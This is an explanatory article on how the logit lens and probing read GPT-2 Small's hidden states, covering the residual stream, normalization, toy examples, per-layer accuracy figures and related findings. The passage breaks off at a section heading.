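# The logit lens and probing: testing whether a small language model's hidden states encode words

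## What are hidden states, and what would it mean for one to encode a word?

The logit lens and probing are two methods for reading the internal states of a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. All of the model's intermediate results are vectors, or long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The logit lens turns a hidden state into a ranking of words. A probe uses one to predict the answer to a question the researcher chose beforehand, such as whether the current word is a noun. Both methods belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

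Researchers often say that a model's middle layers "already encode" some word. This can be true in a weak sense but false in a strong one, and it often leaves unclear whether the word is one the model just processed, one it is about to predict, or neither. Resolving these ambiguities requires some knowledge of how the model works, which is easiest to see in a small model.

The usual example is GPT-2 Small, the smallest of four models that OpenAI described in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reported that it had 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI later said in its code repository, *gpt-2*, that the original counts were wrong, and the figure used today is 124 million. The model is tiny and weak by current standards, but anyone can download it and run it in a browser tab. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026),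 in *Transformer Explainer*, built a teaching tool around a live copy of GPT-2, partly because its architecture resembles that of much later models.

### One sentence through GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small's most likely continuation of "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" is "moon". The example comes from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a preprint that analyzes the model's last layer.

The model receives a sentence as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A tokenizer does the splitting. Many common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. Cho and colleagues show "Data visualization empowers" split into "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". The leading spaces are part of the tokens. According to the *GPT-2* documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, "Hello" at the start of a text is token 15496 and " Hello" after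 a space is token 18435. The model receives these as two different tokens, as separate as any other pair in the vocabulary.

Each token number then selects one row of a table, the embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers (38.6 million parameters, nearly a third of the model). The model adds a second vector of 768 numbers that represents the token's position in the text. At the last position of the example, the result depends only on the token " the" and its position, so it contains no information about astronauts.

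Twelve layers follow, and each changes the vector by adding to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part takes weighted mixtures of information from the current and earlier positions, and it is the only route by which anything travels from one position to another. Whatever the last position comes to hold about "1969" or "astronauts" arrived that way. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It consists of 3,072 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the 768 incoming numbers, passes it through a fixed curve, and adds its own output vector in proportion to the result. In symbols, with LN for a normalization step explained below:

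$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the twelfth layer, it equals the original embedding plus 24 additions, two from each layer. A hidden state is the value of the sum at one position after a given layer. GPT-2 Small has 13 hidden states per position, counting the embedding, so the four tokens of "Data visualization empowers" yield 52 vectors of 768 numbers each. Authors number the layers differently. Balogh counts from zero, so his "layer 10" is the eleventh layer.

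Three steps turn the last hidden state into a prediction. The first is layer normalization:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors learned in training that rescale and shift each entry. GPT-2 Small normalizes twice in every layer and once more at the end, for a total of 25 times (*Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*, 2026). The normalizations inside the layers change only the input to each part of the layer, not the running sum. The final one matters more for what follows because the output depends on the normalized vector, not the raw one.

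The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then multiplies the normalized vector to produce 50,257 scores, called logits, one per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7.

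Because the stream is a sum, the leading word can change and change back within a single layer, and a hidden state taken at a layer boundary doesn't show this. In the astronaut sentence, Balogh found that "moon" already led before the last MLP added its output. Adding the output of just five of that MLP's neurons moved the prediction towards "the", since those five push towards common function words in general. Adding the output of the remaining neurons put "moon" back on top.

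### From the current token to the next

At the last position, the vector starts as " the" and has to end as a prediction of " moon". The 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens, *interpreting GPT* by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, describes how the token at position *i* must turn into the token at position *i* + 1 over the course of the layers. The longer the vector keeps resembling the input, the fewer layers remain to convert it.

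GPT-2's layers have to turn a vector that represents the current token into one that predicts the next. The model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a vector that passed through unchanged would tend to score its own token highly, and the model would mostly repeat what it had just read. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which can at best capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With a shared matrix, it couldn't do even that. Leaving normalization and position aside, the score of "Obama" after "Barack" would be the dot product of their two vectors, which is also the score of "Barack" after "Obama".

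"Turn into" is too strong, though, because layers add to the stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that information written there stays unless a later layer writes its negative. They found hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Later positions also use the states of earlier ones through attention. The state at " astronauts" helps predict the token that follows, but the last position can also get from it the fact that astronauts were involved. A middle-layer state therefore plausibly holds a good deal that has no bearing on its own next token. No attention follows the twelfth layer, so the final state affects only the prediction at its own position.

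### Three claims about words

With this in view, "the hidden state encodes a word" splits into three claims. Take again the last position of the astronaut sentence.

One claim is that the state identifies the token just read, " the". This is true by construction at the embedding, even in a model with random weights, because different tokens select different rows of the table. The claim needs testing only in later layers, where 24 additions may have obscured the original vector.

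Another is that the state predicts the next token, " moon". The model computes its output only from the final state, so that state must contain the prediction, but we need evidence to tell how early the prediction appears. In Balogh's reading, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the MLP of his layer 10, the second-to-last layer.

The third claim is that the state carries a word that is neither, such as "astronauts", from earlier in the sentence, or "Apollo", which occurs nowhere in it. (Both are illustrations, not findings.) This claim needs the most evidence because the architecture doesn't guarantee it at any layer. Such a word is also easy to mistake for a prediction. If a reading of a middle layer returns "planet", the reading alone doesn't show whether the word is a candidate for the next token that later layers rank lower, or whether it reflects the topic of the sentence and has no tendency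 to come next.

Some words are also split into several tokens. "Empowers" has no entry in the vocabulary, so no ranking of tokens can show it. At the position of " em", the correct next token is "powers", but a list of tokens cannot show whether the state there encodes the verb or just a common continuation of " em".

### Features that are not words

Much of what a hidden state may hold is not a word. A lexical feature is information about which word or token is meant, in any of the three senses above, such as the information that " moon" comes next. Text-like features are a wider class that covers anything about the written form of the text, including lexical features, spelling, word endings and the number of characters since the last line break. That count is text-like but not lexical, because it doesn't identify a word.

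A model's confidence in its prediction is separate from the word it predicts. Balogh describes seven neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small that are active on most ordinary text. Before that MLP acts, the most likely token has an average probability of 0.249 where all seven neurons fire and 0.057 where none do. The number that fire therefore tracks the model's confidence, whatever word it predicts.

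Responding to a token and responding to layout can be hard to tell apart. Another of Balogh's neurons responds to paragraph boundaries, but a line break is also a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The neuron could partly be detecting that token.

### Four strengths of "encode"

The verb has at least four meanings in this literature, and they demand different evidence:

- recoverable: some decoder, however complicated, can get the feature out of the state
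- linearly recoverable: a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, compared with a threshold, is enough
- readable in the vocabulary: the model's own final normalization and unembedding, applied to the state, put the word at or near the top
- used: changing the feature in the state changes what the model goes on to output

Recoverability alone is a weak test of encoding. If a state identifies its token, a powerful enough decoder can work out the token and then supply the spelling, the part of speech and the French translation from information stored in the decoder, so its success would be stronger evidence about the decoder than about the state.

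The restriction to weighted sums comes from the architecture. Each part of a layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map (after normalization), so the next layer could pick up a linearly recoverable feature in a single step. However, a linear classifier on 768 numbers can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of 769 points, unless the points line up in special ways. A perfect score on a few hundred training examples is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode the feature, and the classifier has to be tested on examples it has not seen.

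Readability in the vocabulary is stricter than readability by a linear classifier, because the unembedding's weights are already fixed. *interpreting GPT* includes a thought experiment about a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and later parts of the model compensate. The rotation preserves all the information, and a linear classifier fitted to the rotated states would do as well as before, but the unembedding would produce nonsense when applied to a middle layer.

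*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that early states hold information about position that is orthogonal to the unembedding, so it doesn't change the logits. Strict orthogonality would be surprising in GPT-2 Small, because the 50,257 rows of its unembedding matrix almost certainly span all 768 dimensions. But a direction can easily change the logits too little, or too evenly, to bring any particular token to the top.

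The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, so it tests readability in the vocabulary. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states. It tests linear recoverability if the classifier is linear, and plain recoverability if it is not. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) favours the lens because it reuses the model's own output step, whereas probing needs labels and a separate probe at each layer. But labels also let a probe test for properties such as character count or part of speech, which the lens could show at best indirectly, through the words it ranks highly.

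Neither the logit lens nor probing tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. Testing that requires intervening in the computation, and the effect can be small. Balogh describes one neuron in the last MLP, number 2123, that fires strongly on the 11.3% of tokens where the model's prediction is least settled. The neuron is a good indicator of unsettled predictions, yet setting it to zero changes the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1%. Four other neurons almost always fire with it, but silencing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%, so redundancy may be only part of the explanation.

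The experiment shows, for one model and on encyclopedia text, that a neuron can accurately indicate the model's uncertainty and contribute almost nothing to its predictions. The model may still use its uncertainty, because zeroing a neuron removes only that neuron's output. The stream it reads from is unchanged, so the same information is still available to the other 3,071 neurons.

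## How does the logit lens turn a hidden state into words?

The logit lens works because the residual stream is a sum. Write $h_l$ for the hidden state after layer $l$ at one position, and $F_k$ for everything layer $k$ adds there, attention and MLP together. In a model with $L$ layers, the final state equals any earlier state plus all the later additions:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k$$

The model's output step turns this state into the prediction $p$:

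$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k\Big)\Big)$$

The lens does the same with the sum set to zero:

$$\tilde p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)\big)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the lens this way. The lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at any layer and any position. After the last layer there are no later layers to delete, so the lens must reproduce the model's output exactly, which is a useful check on the code. Implementations differ slightly in the normalization. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) applies the model's complete final normalization, as in the formula above, while nostalgebraist left out the normalization's learned scale and shift in the original plots.

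*PatchLens* (2026) describes a reading as the prediction the model would make if it had to stop at that layer. This describes the arithmetic accurately, but GPT-2 was not trained to stop at layer 6. The formula assumes that layer $l$ already uses the output's coordinates, so a direction that favours " moon" at the final layer also favours " moon" at layer $l$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls this assumption the method's critical limitation, because a model may organize its middle layers very differently.

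Treating the later layers' additions as zero is also questionable. Those layers may add much the same vector on every input, and Belrose and colleagues point out that the model can come to rely on it as a constant. Without that constant, a middle-layer state may be unlike anything the output step normally receives. In the preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, based mainly on a newly trained model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, Oskin (2026) estimates that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it received. If that's right, much of what the lens leaves out is routine conversion of the state, which layers carry out regardless of the next token.

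### A model with three words

In a simplified example without normalization, a model has a vocabulary of three words and hidden states of three numbers. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (2, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 2, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 0) for "the". A word's logit is the dot product of its row with the hidden state. After some layer, the state is (0.5, 1, 3), and the remaining layers add (1.5, −0.5, 0).

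| Vector | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "the" | Top word and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state (0.5, 1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | "dog", 0.51 |
| Later addition (1.5, −0.5, 0) | 3 | −1 | 1 | |
| Final state (2, 0.5, 3) | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | "cat", 0.79 |

The lens reads "dog" from the earlier state, but the model outputs "cat".

Every word's row has a zero in the third coordinate, so changing the state's third coordinate from 3 to −50 wouldn't change the logits. But a later layer can use that coordinate, and may have computed its addition from the 3. If so, the earlier state already contained the information the model needed to arrive at "cat", but the lens couldn't show it. *PatchLens* also warns that in real models, information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

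The third coordinate also affects the probabilities through normalization. With plain layer normalization (no learned scale or shift), the earlier state gives "dog" a probability of 0.49. If the third coordinate rises from 3 to 30 while the first two stay the same, the standard deviation grows, and dividing by it shrinks the difference between the first two. The probability of "dog" then falls to 0.35, barely above an even three-way split. A flat distribution from the lens can therefore come from a large value in an unrelated direction or from uncertainty between words.

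### How to summarize a reading

The lens produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer and position, so researchers have to summarize its output. They usually show a grid of layers against positions, with the top token and one number in each cell.

The top-1 token is the one with the highest probability. It is easy to read but doesn't show how far ahead that token is, since a grid cell would read "dog" whether its probability was 0.34 or 0.99. It also doesn't show how the other tokens rank, so a grid can look unchanged over several layers while the eventual answer rises from 20,000th place to second.

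The rank of the final answer, meaning the position of the model's eventual top token in the list at layer $l$, does show that climb. In the toy model, "cat" ranks third of three at the earlier layer and first at the end. But rank doesn't show probability, since a token in second place may have a probability of 0.4 or 0.0004. This measure also tracks the model's final output whether or not that output is correct.

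In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories ending in phrases such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", with 14 kinship words as the possible answers, and applied the lens at the last position. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a much larger model than GPT-2 Small, the correct word was the top token at some middle layers for up to 50% of the longest stories (chains of ten relations). At the final layer, the correct word was on top for only 10%, and the top token was often a row of underscores. The researchers suspect this is partly because the model's later training was for a prompt format they didn't use. Judged by how highly they ranked the model's final output, those middle layers would seem far from an answer, even though they ranked the correct word first.

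Curth and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring the correct answer directly. They also tracked the total probability of all 14 kinship words, to distinguish a state that favours kinship words in general from one that favours the correct one. In almost all their models, which ranged in size from GPT-2 to 14 billion parameters, this total dipped in the last few layers and the distribution spread out again, so a model's final distribution isn't necessarily its sharpest.

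The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution at layer $l$ with the final one:

$$D(p \,\|\, \tilde p_l) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{\tilde p_l(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the lens's distribution matches the model's final one, and it grows as the lens gives less probability to tokens that the model favours in its final output. For the toy model it is 0.93, using natural logarithms. You can't tell from this number alone whether the lens ranks the wrong word first or ranks the right word first but gives it the wrong probability.

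KL divergence isn't a distance either. Swapping the two distributions in the toy model changes the value to 1.20, and the values at successive layers don't measure steps along a path. This misled nostalgebraist, whose first plots measured every layer against the final output and showed an enormous jump right after the input. After commenters on the post objected, he measured from the input instead, and the jump remained but was far smaller.

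*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compares the logit lens distributions of adjacent layers in both directions and averages the two results, so the order of the layers doesn't matter. The average gives a rough idea of how quickly the reading changes with depth. The paper also reports the log probability of the correct token and the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Entropy doesn't identify the predicted word, since a distribution with "cat" at 0.99 has about the same entropy as one with "dog" at 0.99.

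### Reading one component

We can apply the formula to any vector with the right number of entries, including the output of a single attention block or MLP. In the toy model, applying it to the later addition alone gives logits of 3, −1 and 1, which are the differences between the other two rows of the table. So we can attribute a gain of 3 for "cat" to that addition. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this technique direct logit attribution.

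In a real model, normalization complicates the addition, because the divisor depends on the complete final state. The solution is to use that one divisor for every component. Let $a_j$ be the vectors that make up the final state of GPT-2 Small (the embedding and the 24 additions), $\mu_j$ the mean of the entries of $a_j$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the final state's entries, and $w_t$ the row of the unembedding for token $t$. Then the logit is

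$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j w_t \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (a_j - \mu_j)\big) + w_t \cdot \beta$$

This formula is exact, with one term per component. But a component can also affect the output by changing what later layers compute, and the formula includes that effect in those layers' terms.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, instead treat each component as a complete hidden state and normalize it separately before applying the lens. This produces a readable list of words but discards the component's size. Multiplying a vector by 1,000 leaves its normalized form essentially unchanged, so a component too small to affect the prediction can get the same list as one that decides it.

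Applying the logit lens to a component's output alone can give a very different result from applying it to the residual stream after that output is added. For example, GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the lens was applied to the output of the layer-10 attention block alone, "John" ranked first and "Mary" second, at around 2%. After the model added that output to the stream, the lens gave "Mary" almost 93%. One attention head in that block ranked "Mary" last. Earlier work had found that this head lowers the score of the correct name, which a list of its top ten tokens would not show.

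In a second example, a GPT-2 model was given the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", and the probability of "Tokyo" in the stream rose from under 1% to 25% across one attention block. One of the two largest heads in that block read as Japanese concepts (top token "Yamato") and the other as "cities". Katz and Belinkov interpret "Tokyo" as the sum of the two. This interpretation of a single prompt is plausible but untested, since they ran no interventions.

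The vector also has to be one that the model adds to the stream. Inside an attention block, each head first produces a short vector, and another matrix, $W_O$, converts the heads' vectors into the block's output. Katz and Belinkov tested this on 100 factual prompts with GPT-2 Medium, comparing the heads' top 50 tokens with those of the attention block, the layer and the final state. They found no relation without $W_O$, but when they applied it, the overlap grew with depth, apart from a drop in the last layers. Overlap is a crude measure, since two lists of synonyms would score zero. Wang's toolkit can read four points in each layer, including both single outputs and running sums. The same kind of word grid can therefore show either what a component adds or what the stream holds, and the two need different interpretations.

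Contributions also largely cancel each other. Oskin breaks the logit down further, into single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the negative contributions to the predicted token's logit added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, and about twenty times in his main model. Other components may therefore cancel a neuron's large positive contribution to "cat". In the main model, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net total for a prediction. Eight were enough to produce the same token when Oskin zeroed every other neuron and attention channel at that position, whereas eight random ones never did so in 115 predictions. So the attributions have some connection to what the model does, at least for the largest net contributors.

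### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* applied the lens mainly to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Its main example uses a passage from the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

The readings followed a rough progression. Early layers often gave nonsense, such as "Garland". The next layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and later layers gave better guesses and refined them. Some positions skipped a stage. After "GPT-3, an", the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor", which would complete "autoreceptor", and then the correct "oregressive". The readings approach the model's output, which can be wrong. After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and ended on a comma, but the text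 continued with "billion".

By the middle layers, the token that the model ultimately ranked first usually ranked high, even where it wasn't yet first. This evidence is only suggestive, because nostalgebraist inspected a few passages by eye and didn't establish how often the pattern holds. A commenter later found a paper, published a few months before the post, that used essentially the same technique on BERT, an earlier language model.

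He wrote a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, and looked at the second "say", where the model only has to repeat the earlier phrase. The model did predict "plasma", but to his surprise the word ranked poorly until the very last layers, where it rose to the top. In another text that repeated the same pattern, the lower half of the layers showed no sign of it even after several repetitions.

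He concluded that the model keeps a representation of "plasma" good enough to copy, but retrieves it only at the end. The lens can't confirm that the retrieval happens late, because the top-1 token and the rank would look the same under two different explanations. A late attention head may fetch the word from its first occurrence, in which case the state at "say" holds nothing about it until then. Or the word may arrive much earlier, in a direction that barely affects the logits, like the third coordinate of the toy model, and a late layer then converts it.

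### Why does the method work at all?

Nostalgebraist's thought experiment about rotated layers shows that the unembedding may not produce meaningful words from a middle layer, even when the computation is unchanged. In the toy model, rotating the first two coordinates by a quarter turn changes the state from (0.5, 1, 3) to (1, −0.5, 3), and the lens's output changes from "dog" to "cat".

He gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its states like this, and the first is residual connections. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so it can keep the existing coordinates by adding nothing. To rotate every possible state, it would have to add the exact difference between the rotated and original vectors, in addition to anything else it computes.

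Later work on compressing models supports this part and makes the thought experiment more precise. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that applying one rotation consistently throughout a model leaves its output unchanged. Models like GPT-2 first need their layer normalization rewritten in an equivalent form. *ARO* (2026) likewise requires the same rotation in the embeddings, every layer and the output step. The lens still works after such a rotation because the unembedding rotates too. In the toy model, if we rotate the three word vectors along with the hidden state, the logits are 1, 2 and 1.5 again.

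The lens fails only if the rotation differs between layers. Ashkboos and colleagues show that varying the rotation this way requires an extra matrix on the residual connection, which can't be folded into the existing weights. GPT-2 has no such matrix, so the model in the thought experiment has a different architecture from GPT-2, unless what its layers add to the hidden state has the same effect as the rotation.

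Trained models do seem to change coordinates somewhat from layer to layer. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the states at different layers weren't aligned with each other, so they needed a separate rotation for each layer. In Oskin's experiments, a vector added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. He also found that the output's coordinates could not predict what one middle-layer component passes to another (a correlation of −0.02), while the receiving layer's own coordinates gave 0.28. He concludes that the stream reaches the output's coordinates only in the last few layers. This is hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's remark that GPT-2 is in output space "the whole way", though the models and tests differ, and a sensible-looking list of words may require only a small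 part of the vector to line up with the unembedding.

The second part of nostalgebraist's explanation is weight decay, a penalty in training on the sum of the squared weights. One change of size $c$ adds $c^2$ to the penalty, while $n$ equal steps add only $n(c/n)^2 = c^2/n$, so training favours many small changes over one big one. The post doesn't test this argument, which would require training otherwise identical models with different amounts of weight decay. Even if the argument is right, it explains only why the readings change smoothly, because many small steps can still add up to a large rotation.

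Some evidence supports gradual refinement, though it comes from Pythia 6.9B, a model over 50 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's addition with the gradient of the prediction loss, which points in the direction that makes the prediction worse. In every layer, the addition pointed at least slightly against the gradient 95% of the time or more. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in magnitude, but much stronger than for random vectors. They also deleted layers one at a time, and only deleting the first seriously damaged the predictions. A layer can evidently work with input from two layers below, so neighbouring layers must use similar coordinates. This doesn't show that a middle layer shares coordinates with the output.

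GPT-2 also benefits from using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which Katz and Belinkov give as the reason the lens is possible. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that a shared matrix ends up more like the unembedding matrix of a comparable model with separate matrices than like its embedding matrix. The stream in a model with a shared matrix therefore starts out close to the output's coordinates. But sharing the matrix isn't enough, since Oskin's main model does so too and he still found its middle layers far from those coordinates. Residual connections aren't enough either. OPT 125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small, has them, but Belrose and colleagues found that the lens is poor at extracting predictions from it.

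## At which layer do tokens become predictable in small models?

The answer depends on whether we mean the token that actually comes next in the text or the model's final prediction, which is the token it ranks first after its last layer. The two often differ. For example, GPT-2 predicted a comma after "model with 175". A lens's accuracy is how often its top token matches the text, and it stays low in a small model because the model gets most tokens wrong. We can also measure agreement, or how often the lens matches the final prediction. Agreement is always 100% at the last layer, even if the model predicts poorly.

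The answer also depends on whether the token has to stay on top. Suppose the top tokens at five successive layers were "the", "moon", "planet", "moon" and "moon". "Moon" first ranks top at the second layer but stays there only from the fourth. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) call the fourth the saturation layer, because the top token no longer changes after it. They apply the same idea to lower ranks. In one of their examples, "toy" holds first place from layer 44, "ball" holds second from layer 45 and "ribbon" holds third from layer 46. Saturation refers to the model's final choice, so a token can saturate early and still be wrong.

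### GPT-2 Small, layer by layer

Balogh measured the accuracy of logit lens and tuned lens readings after every layer of GPT-2 Small, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Layer 11 is the last. The final column is a running total of the one before it.

| After layer | Logit lens accuracy | Tuned lens accuracy | First right at this layer (tuned) | Right at this layer or earlier (tuned) |
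|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% | 22.4% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% | 34.3% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% | 40.2% |
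| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 43.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% | 46.9% |

Tokens become predictable over several layers rather than at a single one. The complete model ranks the right token first 39% of the time. The tuned lens reaches about half that accuracy after layer 6, the seventh of twelve, while the logit lens passes half only after layer 8. Balogh divides the rise in accuracy into a slow early phase, a fast phase at layers 7 to 9 and a final phase, and he says results from both lenses confirm this. However, the slowdown at the end is much clearer with the tuned lens, whose accuracy rises by only 2.4 and 1.7 points in the last two layers, while the logit lens still gains almost 5 points in each.

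A useful baseline for the early percentages is the score from guessing "the" at every position. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that "the" makes up around 4–5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia, so this guess would score about as well on such text as the logit lens does on GPT-2 Small's first four layers. The tuned lens already scores well above this baseline after layer 0.

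Balogh labels the fourth column "first lock-in", but he defines it as the share of tokens that first reach the top at that layer, whether or not they stay there. The column adds up to about 47%, but the final prediction is right for only 39% of tokens. So for about 8% of all tokens, or one in six of those that ever reached the top, the tuned lens ranked the right token first at some layer and the model then ranked another token first.

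*PatchLens* warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first midway, and these figures show that this happens regularly in a small model. The losses build up gradually, since the gap between the last column and the tuned lens's accuracy widens at every layer, with about a third of it added in the last two. Belrose and colleagues remark that GPT-2's readings converge roughly monotonically on the final answer. The two findings are compatible because average accuracy can rise steadily while individual tokens gain and lose first place.

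Balogh also counted gains and losses within the last layer. At the 77,950 positions where all seven of the neurons that tend to fire on ordinary text were active, the last MLP moved the right token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. This is a net gain at about 5% of positions, though the MLP made one of these two changes at more than 14%.

However, a lost token doesn't always mean that the model lost knowledge. If a lens returns "the" whenever a state gives it little information, it will sometimes be right by luck, and a later layer that adds context may replace "the" with a sensible but wrong alternative. The table can't distinguish these cases from ones where the model had computed the right answer and then discarded it.

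### Does a second measurement agree?

The table comes from a single-author preprint about one model and one kind of text. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) provide a partial independent measurement in *What Survives Distillation?*. Using 1,000 samples from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, they compared GPT-2 Small with DistilGPT-2, a model with six layers and 82 million parameters trained to imitate GPT-2. They call their method a tuned logit lens, but the formula they give is the ordinary logit lens.

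The paper reports only the difference and the ratio between the two models' accuracies, which together imply that GPT-2's accuracy was about 4%, 4%, 7%, 11% and 19% after layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Balogh's logit lens figures for those layers are 3.0%, 3.9%, 5.9%, 10.8% and 22.7%, which are close given how different the texts are.

The last row doesn't fit, because it implies a final accuracy of around 20%, about half of Balogh's, on text that GPT-2 predicts much better (a perplexity of 11.5, against 31.8 on Balogh's data). The methods section also pairs DistilGPT-2's layers with GPT-2's layers 7 and 9, but the results use layers 6 and 8. The agreement therefore supports the slow start in Balogh's table but adds little evidence about the later layers.

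By the same arithmetic, DistilGPT-2 reaches about 26% after its fifth layer, roughly four times GPT-2's accuracy after five layers. (The paper's text describes the smaller model as underperforming here, but its ratio of 3.95 is DistilGPT-2's accuracy divided by GPT-2's, which means DistilGPT-2 is more accurate.) At that point DistilGPT-2 has one layer left, while GPT-2 has seven. Layer numbers therefore don't carry over from one model to another. The fraction of the model's depth at which tokens become predictable is a better guide, though it also varies between models.

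Neither study measures the layer at which the model's own prediction settles. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the logit lens to six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and found that tokens settle late in most of them. The layer varies by token and by model. The smallest of the six has about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, so the result may not hold for GPT-2 Small.

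### Frequent words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues studied what models predict in the layers before the prediction settles. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *interpreting GPT*), Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They grouped the top predicted token at each layer by its frequency in Wikipedia: the ten most frequent tokens, the next 90, the next 900 and the rest. The ten most frequent make up about a quarter of the corpus.

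In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third at the last layer. Most of the early predictions also changed. About 80% of the first-layer predictions from this group differed from the model's final choice, as did close to 100% of those from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". An early layer has gathered little context, so the best available prediction is a common word, which later layers replace with one that fits the context.

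In the same models, the logit lens gives the opposite result, with tokens from the rarest group dominating its early readings. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states. If its output there is close to arbitrary, the top token will usually come from the rarest group because that group is the largest, containing all but 1,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. This would also explain early readings such as "Garland" in nostalgebraist's plots.

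But the tuned lens may have a bias of its own. Its training makes it match the model's final output as closely as the state allows. If a state contained no usable information, the best a tuned lens could do would be to return the model's average output, which has words like "the" at the top. The frequent words would then come from the training of the lens, and the model wouldn't have guessed anything. Gupta and colleagues offer three replies to this concern:

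- They averaged the probability that each token received over many passages. The tuned lens's averages in early layers matched those of the final output, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little. This rules out a lens that exaggerates frequent words, but a lens that always returned the average output would pass the same test.
- They argue that a biased lens would favour frequent words at every layer, since the training objective is the same throughout. This is unconvincing, because a lens needs to fall back on averages only where the state is uninformative.
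- They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers.

The retraining experiment is the best evidence that early states themselves favour frequent words, because a lens that had only learned how common "the" is should have lost most of its tendency to predict it. But the experiment tested only that one word. Whichever explanation is right, the top token in the first few layers is a very poor indicator of the model's final prediction.

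### Function words and fixed phrases

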